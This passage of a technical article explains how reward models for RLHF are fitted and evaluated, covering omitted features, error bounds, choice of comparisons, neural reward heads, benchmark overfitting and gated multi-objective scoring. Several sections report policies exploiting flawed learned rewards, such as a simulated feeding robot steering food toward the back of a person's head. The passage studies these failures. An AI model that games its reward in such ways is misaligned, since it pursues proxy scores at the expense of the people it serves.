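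The second distortion occurs even when the missing feature is unrelated to length. Suppose the longer response is the only correct one in half the pairs and the only wrong one in the other half. It wins 92% of comparisons in the first half and 17% in the second, which averages 54%, so the fitted weight for length falls to 0.17. The weight shrinks because the unrecorded feature acts as noise, and a logistic model fits noisier choices with smaller weights. A feature with a true weight of 0.8 would likewise get 0.35. The ratio between the two recorded features' weights therefore barely changes, whereas omitting a correlated feature does change it. The damage grows when a policy optimises the resulting score.

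One way to check for a missing feature is to add it to the model and see whether the predictions improve, though this works only for features that have been measured. To compare predictions, *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) proposes counting how often one model assigns a higher probability to the actual outcome than another model does. In its simulations, the correct model did so well over half the time when compared with models that lacked a variable.

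Rankings of chatbots use the same regression. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French comparison site Compar:IA, first fits a weight for each chatbot from users' votes. It then adds the differences in presentation between the two responses to the regression, so that a chatbot gets less credit for formatting or length. The paper warns that the remaining weight "should not be read as pure skill", since unmeasured differences can still contribute to it.

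Developers can also balance the data so that length no longer predicts the winner. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing weakened the link between reward and length. Balancing also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers preferred the longer response, presumably because some of the extra length was useful.

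The opposite mistake is to include features that only happen to accompany good behaviour. When *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) added such features to its experiments, the behaviour of policies trained on the resulting rewards differed much more from that in the comparison data.

### Error bounds, and why a good fit can give a bad policy

Suppose the feature list is complete and the true reward really is a weighted sum. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, asked how close the fitted weights ŵ then come to the true weights w*. In its simplest form, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

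‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The matrix Σ is the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ over the data, so the left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score difference over the pairs in the dataset. The bound halves when the number of comparisons quadruples, and it grows with the square root of the number of features.

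The remaining term, γ, is the smallest value p(1 − p) can take with the permitted weights and features. It is 0.25 if every comparison is a coin flip, but drops to 0.018 if scores can differ by 4. This makes the bound much looser, because lopsided comparisons contain little information about how large the difference in scores is.

The bound covers only pairs like those in the data, but a policy is optimised to produce the response with the highest score, which may be of a kind that labellers rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues use an example with four responses to prove that this mismatch can make the policy fail. We can call the example's two informative features "invented citation", with a true weight of −1, and "clear layout", with a true weight of 0.1.

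| Response | Invented citation | Clear layout | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Labellers compare A with B many times, which determines the weight on layout. They compare B with C only once, and B has a 27% chance of winning. If B wins, the fitted weight on invented citations is positive, and a policy that maximises the fitted score picks A or B, which are worse than D by at least 1.0. More comparisons of A with B cannot correct the weight on invented citations, because both contain one, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however large the dataset becomes.

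Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate. It considers all the weights within the error bound of the fitted ones and gives each policy the lowest score that any of those weights would give it. For a policy with average features φ, measured relative to a reference point v, this works out as

pessimistic score = ŵ · (φ − v) − f √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

where f is the size of the error bound and λI is a small addition that keeps the matrix invertible. The subtracted term is large for feature combinations that the comparisons rarely tested. Take C as the reference point, with 999 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C. If λ is negligible, the square root is about 32 for A and B but only about 1 for D.

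As long as the true weights lie within the error bound, no response's pessimistic score can exceed its true advantage over C. A therefore scores at most −0.9 and B at most −1.0, whichever way the single comparison went. C scores zero, so the policy picks either C or D, and it settles on D as the comparisons of A with B accumulate.

The repair's guaranteed loss is proportional to the same square root, evaluated for the best policy. It is therefore small only if the comparisons test the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference point, though they need not cover every bad response. If they miss those features, the method still guarantees a result close to that of any policy they do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

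These results assume that the features are known and that the true reward is linear in them. If a feature is missing, more data can shrink the error bound around the wrong weights. For nonlinear rewards, the corresponding bound includes an error that more data does not eliminate. Developers cannot run the exact method on a neural network, and the authors see the usual KL penalty as a practical substitute.

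The paper also examines rankings, which the InstructGPT team split into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of the rest. With the three scores from the earlier example, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.8, the chance of ranking the correct answer first and the padded one second is 0.34 × 0.77 = 0.26. Both approaches converge on the true weights, but fitting whole rankings is more precise with large datasets because the pairs taken from one ranking are not independent.

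### Choosing which comparisons to label

Generating responses costs little compared with paying people to judge them, so a developer can generate many candidate pairs and choose which ones to label. Statisticians call this problem optimal design. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) choose how often to ask each question to maximise the determinant of the matrix Σ that the questions will produce, because a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. The determinant is zero if some combination of weights goes untested, as when correct answers are always longer.

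This choice also provably minimises the worst-case uncertainty over all the candidate questions. For d features, it never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 distinct questions, however many candidates there are. With fourteen features, that limit is 105. Because the calculation does not use the answers, the developer can finish it before any labelling starts.

Choosing questions at random can be much worse than using the optimal design. In one example from Mukherjee and colleagues, only one question in the whole collection involves a particular feature. If the collection has 1,000 questions, random choice asks that question only one time in a thousand on average. The error bound for random choice therefore grows with the size of the collection, while the bound for the optimal design does not. They derive these bounds for people who rate each response separately, and report similar results for rankings.

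How informative a comparison is depends on how close the call is, as well as on the features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses comparisons for the last layer of a neural reward model using the Fisher information, which multiplies each pair's contribution by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. This favours pairs that differ widely in their features but are still close calls.

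In the worked fit, the precision depends heavily on which pairs are compared. The length comparisons were between answers 100 words apart, which left a standard error of about 260 words on the value of a correct answer. With answers 500 words apart, the error would have been about 110 words. If those 100 comparisons had instead set a correct answer against a wrong one 500 words longer, labellers would have split almost evenly and the error would have been about 50 words. The calculation assumes that each extra word counts the same, and the designer needs a rough idea of the weights to know which pairs will be close.

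Precise weights matter only because they help produce a better policy, so Han and colleagues choose pairs by their effect on the final policy when developers train it with direct preference optimisation. They prove upper and lower limits on the policy's shortfall. Both limits depend on a single matrix, which changes with the pairs people label. In experiments with film reviews and assistant conversations, their designs needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

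Shi and Knox construct hypothetical pairs that each cut the remaining region of possible weights roughly in half. The number of questions needed grows linearly with the number of features, up to logarithmic factors, and only logarithmically with the required precision. But the method treats each answer as a hard constraint, so one mistake can permanently exclude the true weights. Logistic regression needs more answers but can tolerate mistakes.

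### Asking people about single features

A preference label records which response the labeller preferred, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how, if the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be polite, the fitted model may reward politeness even when it played no part in the choice. A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by asking labellers for their reasons.

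Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two items they prefer, and also which item they prefer on each feature. With mushrooms, for example, they ask about size and colour separately. The loss is a weighted average of two parts:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole items + β × loss on single features

People also describe which features mattered, and the method treats the features they leave out as irrelevant. It then creates new pairs by swapping the values of those features between the two items, keeping the same winner. For example, if a person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, the method adds the pair (0, 2) and (10, 1), with (0, 2) as the winner. With three unmentioned features, one answer yields seven extra pairs.

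The gradient explains why swapping helps. When correct answers are always 100 words longer, every pair has Δ = (1, 1). If labellers mention only correctness, each swap adds a pair with Δ = (1, −1). At a length weight of zero, the two pairs' gradients for that weight cancel, so the fit keeps it at zero and puts all the weight on correctness.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms and booking flights. It learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than methods that used only whole-item preferences, and in a user study the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort. The method depends on people knowing their own reasons. If length swayed a labeller who mentioned only correctness, the swapped pairs remove length's real influence from the learned reward. This is useful to a developer who wants to reward what people endorse on reflection, but it makes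 the model worse at predicting what they choose. Some preferences also don't break down into features. The paper's example is a person who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size or bounce.

### Whether people judge by summed reward

All of these methods assume that people prefer whatever has the higher reward. When labellers compare sequences of actions, such as clips of a robot or a game, the methods usually assume that they judge each clip by the total reward within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that people also consider where a clip starts and where it leads. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer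 the second.

They propose that people judge by regret instead, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose each step towards a goal costs one point, as does each step away from it. Two steps in either direction total −2. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, but the steps away have a regret of 4, because each one costs a point and adds another one-point step to the remaining journey.

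To test this, they taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with rewards given as amounts of money. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each theory predicted held-out choices by the average negative log-probability it gave those choices.

| Theory of how people choose | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
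| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Summed reward assigned the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.54 on a typical pair (the geometric mean), and regret assigned it about 0.57. Regret fits better, but both theories leave most of the variation unexplained. With the largest training sets, both led to policies that were close to optimal, though regret needed fewer preferences to reach that level.

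A reward model can match every human comparison and still reward the wrong behavior. If clips have equal lengths, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison, yet it can reverse the task. For example, a van that loses a point per step should reach its destination quickly, but if two points are added to every step, it earns the most by never arriving.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same team, partly defends the usual method. It shows that if people judge by regret, a fit that assumes they judge by summed reward learns each action's advantage, meaning how much worse the action is than the best available one. Using this advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. Estimation errors break this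 condition and can make a policy seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason. Extending the comparisons to include steps after the task has ended reduces the problem but does not remove it.

For chatbots, the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the score. Labellers compare single responses, and training maximises the score of one response at a time. Under the regret theory, that score already accounts for where the response leads the conversation, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct and the computation is the same. The difference would matter if a developer added up scores across a long conversation, because later consequences would be counted more than once.

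*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) agrees that the theories differ little for single-step decisions. For longer tasks, it suggests training people or rewording the question so that their judgments follow the theory the fit assumes. Training shifted people's choices towards the chosen theory, but rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the fit instead. It replaces the reward in the preference formula with negative regret and trains language models directly on the result.

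## Neural reward models, which learn their own features

The fits above used features that somebody had chosen. A neural reward model is instead built from a language model, which already computes thousands of numbers about any text it processes. The developer fits weights to those numbers and usually also adjusts how the model computes them, so nobody has to write a list of features.

### From a language model to a single score

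The program first joins the prompt and the response into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector takes in information from the tokens before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a common starting point, each vector has 4,096 entries. Only the last token comes after all the others, so only its vector can reflect the whole response. The reward model takes this final hidden state, h, and applies one linear layer:

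r(x,y) = w · h(x,y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

A language model normally multiplies the vector from its last layer by a large table, with one row of weights for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens it could write next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how developers replace that table with a single row, which produces the score. The guide gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters for these models. Computing a score takes one pass through the network, whereas a grader that writes out its reasoning needs another pass for every token it writes.

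The compositional models of Go and colleagues had 14 weights, whereas this linear layer has 4,096, enough to memorise thousands of labels. If the feature differences Δᵢ of 4,096 pairs are linearly independent, the equations w · Δᵢ = 1 have an exact solution w, which ranks every pair as labelled even if the labels are random. Neural reward models therefore need far more comparisons than the few hundred that sufficed for 14 features.

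### Frozen features and trained features

The approach that takes the least compute leaves the language model as it is and fits only w. The developer computes h once for each response, then fits w with the logistic regression of the previous section, which has a convex loss. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes one such model, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, whose developers fitted only the linear layer on top of Llama 3 8B.

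When the network is frozen, training can change only the weights w on the features it already computes. If some of those features register the presence of a citation but none differs between real and invented citations, no choice of w can reward real ones more.

Training the whole network removes this limit. The loss for a pair in which labellers preferred A to B is still −log σ(w · (h_A − h_B)), but h now depends on the network's own parameters, θ. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to (1 − p)(h_A − h_B), as before, and changes the network in proportion to

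(1 − p) ∇_θ [w · h_A − w · h_B]

where p is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. The second change reshapes the features so that the preferred response scores higher and the other one lower. The loss is no longer convex, so two training runs on the same data can end with different features.

Low-rank adaptation is a compromise between the two. It keeps each large matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a correction of rank 32 needs only about 262,000.

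### What learned features add and what they hide

Learned features can capture qualities that no designer thought to list, and many of these features come from the language model's earlier training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting points on the same sets of preference data. In mathematics, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model known for its mathematical ability, beat those built on Llama-based models ten times the size. Both groups had learned from the preference data to reward correct answers, but the Qwen models were better at recognising them.

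Nobody can read the learned features, and the individual weights mean little because different weights can produce the same scores. For any invertible matrix A, replacing the hidden state h with Ah and the weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw would leave every score unchanged. Researchers can extract more readable features from the hidden state, but the model itself returns only a score.

A neural reward model can also learn features that only correlate with good behaviour in the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* demonstrated this in 2022 with simulated robots. The researchers fitted neural rewards to 52,326 comparisons per task, labelled using a known true reward, and then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

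| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference between their positions therefore rose and fell together, and the network learned the signed difference. That quantity keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the trained robot carried the food towards the back of the person's head. The learned reward averaged 277 for this policy and 124 for the policy that fed people properly. The training algorithm had maximised the reward it was given, so the fault lay in the reward. The held-out comparisons did not reveal this fault because they came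 from the same kind of attempts as the training data.

In text, elaborate presentation can have the same role as the signed difference. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their style. The more elaborate answer is correct in the easy pairs and incorrect in the hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B ranked 87.6% of the easy pairs correctly, 70.6% of the pairs with matching styles and 42.4% of the hard pairs, where guessing would average 50%. Size alone does not fix the problem, since a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia ranked only 47.8% of the hard pairs correctly. But an 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on tens of millions of preference pairs, reached 86.5%.

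### Values inherited from the starting model

Some of what a reward model rewards comes from the pretrained model it is built on, rather than from the labellers or the designer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

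The questions came in 54 versions, half of them positive, like the one above, and half negative, such as those asking for "the worst thing ever". On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. On the negative versions, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the language models gave these words before any reward training.

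They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data reduced the gap, and the two became close at roughly 100,000. A model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. The gap was also large in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their method deliberately preserved the starting model's language abilities and may have preserved its values too.

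This is probably because preference data rarely compare freedom with love, so the loss hardly depends on how the model ranks them. The starting network then determines the ranking, just as the penalty on large weights determines any weight in a logistic regression that the comparisons leave undetermined. A developer who chooses a base model for its accuracy is therefore also choosing how the reward model will score answers that the comparisons don't cover. However, the evidence comes mostly from very short answers, and it is based on scores rather than the behaviour of policies trained on them.

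### Adding named features to the text

If a network can miss or misuse simple properties of a response, a developer can measure those properties separately and supply them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* does this with response length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. If f is the list of these four features, a is the list of their weights and each bⱼ is a further vector of weights, the score has the form

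r(x,y) = w · h + a · f + f₁(b₁ · h) + f₂(b₂ · h) + f₃(b₃ · h) + f₄(b₄ · h)

The last four terms let the effect of a named feature depend on the text. For example, toxicity might count for more in a reply to a distressed user than in a quotation from a novel. These terms also make the model harder to interpret, because the full weight on feature j is aⱼ + bⱼ · h, which varies between responses.

The researchers tested the design with ten language models on HH-RLHF, the collection of assistant conversations that Go and colleagues also used. They measured ROC AUC, which is 1 if the scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones perfectly and 0.5 if they do no better than chance. With text alone, the best model scored 0.74 and the other nine scored between 0.58 and 0.69. Adding the named features raised the best model's score to 0.84 and each of the others by between 0.07 and 0.10. The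 best model's accuracy on pairs rose from 72% to 83%.

These are large gains from features that hardly distinguish the two groups of responses. Preferred responses were only 2.87 words longer on average, and their similarity to the prompt was almost the same. The refusal indicator flagged 72–73% of both groups, so many that it probably catches ordinary phrases as well as refusals. The paper attributes the gains to weak features becoming useful in combination, but its figures are at least as much evidence that the features overlap. Added separately, the four features raised the best model's AUC by 0.03, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.05, a total of 0.16, while all four together raised it by 0.10.

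Weak text-only models may also explain the gains. A network that receives the whole response can in principle compute its length and detect whether it is a refusal. The two largest gains came from toxicity and similarity scores computed by separate trained models, so these features added outside knowledge. The ten models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and several were not designed to score responses. The paper reports no tests on other datasets and no policy trained on the new scores. A strong reward model trained on millions of comparisons might gain much less. A policy could also learn to exploit the added features, as it can any other part of the score.

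### How developers test reward models

A raw score has no absolute meaning, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the calibration of its probabilities and its effect on the system that uses it. Most benchmarks measure only accuracy. The original RewardBench, from 2024, measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher, and the best models now do so more than 97% of the time.

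Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Five of the six subjects are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

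The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that did well on RM-Bench had the highest average in the paper, 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a grader, scored 79.5 overall but beat the Skywork model in mathematics by 89.8 to 77.6. A version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million comparisons averaged 86.5 in July 2025, though later systems may have passed it.

Precise instructions remain difficult, and the model that scored 84.1 got 66.3 on them. In October 2026, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reported 55.0 on the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 for a grader that can use software tools, and 41.9 for the best of the other systems it compared. The two papers may not have scored the questions in the same way, but a single linear layer on a small network is evidently still competitive. One argument for graders is transparency. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and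 colleagues (2026) object that a scalar reward model compresses its evidence into an opaque score. In their system, a language model consults checklists, reference answers and code checkers, and records its findings on each criterion before it gives a verdict.

High benchmark scores can also come from training data that resemble the test. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the Skywork team removed 4,957 pairs from an early training set because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) tested for subtler overlap using 154 multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, JudgeBench. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which don't affect whether an answer is right.

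The accuracy of the Skywork model trained on 40 million comparisons fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. One of them, which had scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, fell from 74.7% to 70.1% and so finished ahead of the 40-million-comparison model. Wang regards this as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark, but not as proof that the benchmark's questions were in the training data, which Skywork has not released. RewardBench 2 came out only weeks before the model, so its questions had less opportunity to get into the training data.

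### What accuracy fails to predict about training

Even a properly measured accuracy score poorly predicts how a policy will turn out after training on the reward. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues give one reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy writes a good answer about half the time, a mediocre one about half the time, and gibberish almost never. A reward model that scores the three at 1, 0.98 and −1 ranks them perfectly, but the two answers the policy usually writes are only 0.02 apart. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the initial push towards the good answer would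 be 50 times stronger.

Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse of its cube root. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

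They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model in place of the true reward. They trained several proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those from a public dataset. They also built an artificial proxy that kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores closer together. The table shows four of these proxies, with all scores on a common scale.

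| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfect ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect proxies worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect proxies and could then fall.

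After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the artificial one is partly why the correlation with accuracy is negative. High variance was not enough by itself in a second experiment, where a public reward model with a RewardBench score of only 65.4 had the highest variance for every policy tested. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but they did not carry over to the true reward.

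Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Malik and colleagues' results fit this. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each question from seven standard tests, and the quality of the choices correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

Reinforcement learning gave different results when Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, against 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had started from different language models, even if the reward model's benchmark score was among the highest. Razin and colleagues' theory allows for such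 reversals, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and similar scores to another's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top-ranked reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

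## Weights that change with the prompt or the person

A neural reward model can treat a question about poisons differently from a question about long division, because its hidden state depends on the prompt as well as the response. A weighted sum of named scores can't do this if its weights are fixed. Safety should matter a lot for the first question and hardly at all for the second, but it gets the same weight in both. Fixed weights are also the same for everyone, including people who want opposite things from an answer.

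Mu and colleagues partly avoided the problem with prompts by sorting requests into three types, each with its own list of features. Some later systems use a network to set the weights for each prompt, and others fit separate weights for each person.

### A gate that sets the weights

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that learns from ratings before it learns from comparisons. Many preference pairs were originally ratings, and the conversion discards how far apart the ratings were. Two responses rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two rated 2 and 3.

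ArmoRM predicts 19 kinds of rating, called objectives, which come from eight datasets and include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty, safety and the readability of code. The team rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1. They kept similar objectives from different datasets separate because the raters differed. About 200 people in the United States rated one dataset, and GPT-4 rated another. No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones.

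The features are the hidden state h of a Llama 3 8B reward model that several of the same researchers had earlier helped to train on preference pairs. Wang and colleagues froze that network and fitted only a linear layer, V, which turns the hidden state into 19 predicted ratings:

r(x,y) = Vᵀh(x,y), with V chosen to minimise the average of ‖Vᵀh(x,y) − ratings‖²

This is ordinary linear regression, and a CPU can solve it. The predictions have a flaw, however. Most of them rise with verbosity, and no combination with non-negative weights can cancel that. The second step therefore subtracts a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each objective:

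r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

λᵢ is the multiple that makes the correlation between r′ᵢ and verbosity zero over a reference dataset. For Pearson correlation, it equals the original correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. If helpfulness has a correlation of 0.5 with verbosity and the two standard deviations are equal, λ is 0.5. Wang and colleagues used rank correlation, which has no such simple formula. The correction holds on average over the reference data, so verbosity could still raise scores for some kinds of prompt and lower them for others.

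The third part is the gate, a small neural network that takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns one number zᵢ per objective. The softmax function turns these numbers into non-negative weights that sum to one, and the score is the weighted sum:

gᵢ(x) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

R(x,y) = g₁(x) r′₁(x,y) + g₂(x) r′₂(x,y) + … + g₁₉(x) r′₁₉(x,y)

The gate doesn't receive the response, so two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, and a policy can't shift the weights by rewording its answer. In a long conversation, the policy has some influence over the weights because the prompt includes its earlier replies.

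Finally, the team fitted the gate to about a million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[R(x,A) − R(x,B)])

The extra scale β is needed because the ratings run from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to 1, so scores would rarely differ by more than 1. Without β, a difference of 1 gives a probability of only 0.73.

A made-up example with two objectives shows why the gate helps. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Suppose the safety predictor also scores cautious replies slightly higher even when the prompt is a sum, because it was trained mostly on dangerous requests. The gate weights helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1 for the sum, and helpfulness at 0.2 and safety at 0.8 for the prompt about poison.

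| Prompt and response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Corrected helpfulness | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: full solution | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 |
| Sum: cautious hint | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63 |
| Poison: instructions | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30 |
| Poison: refusal | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.02 + 0.64 = 0.66 |

The gated score is higher for the full solution and the refusal than for their alternatives. No fixed weights that sum to one could produce both results, because the full solution scores higher only if the safety weight is below 0.4, and the refusal scores higher only if it is above 0.5.

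On the original RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its frozen network and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo used as a grader. Later models have long since passed all three. Compared with the reward model it was built on, ArmoRM gained 11.7 points on difficult chat questions and 10.9 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues report no version with fixed weights, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the gate and how much from the ratings and the additional training.

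### Fixed weights chosen by entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the gate directly in *ENCORE* by comparing several ways of weighting the same set of scores. They chose ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding toxic language, and had Llama 3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule from 0 to 1. They then trained a smaller model to predict the ten ratings.

Their method sets the weights from the entropy of each rule's ratings, which measures how evenly the ratings spread over the possible values:

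H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses that received the rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and it is highest if all ratings are equally common. Across the ten rules, those with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one safety dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. The extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), found −0.89 with twenty rules and a smaller grader.

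Each rule's weight therefore falls as its entropy rises:

wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ)

The entropy adjustment is gentle. With the default τ = 2, a rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.65 times the weight of one with an entropy of 2. If the grader used eleven different ratings, entropy could not exceed 2.4, and no rule could get more than about 3.3 times the weight of another. The weights are the same for every prompt, and computing them takes no training or preference labels, although the model that predicts the ratings still has to be trained.

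The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks. Two of the five appear separately: "Do Not Answer", where the model should prefer a refusal, and a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, where it should prefer an answer.

| Weights | All safety tasks | Do Not Answer | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| From entropy | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |
| Trained gate | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
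| Equal | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Random | 84.2% | 81.6% | 65.3% |
| One rule at random | 76.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |

The trained gate beat equal weights by only half a point. This is a weak result for gating, but all of these prompts concern safety, and a gate helps most when prompts cover very different subjects, such as poisons and arithmetic. ENCORE's lead over the gate comes almost entirely from one task.

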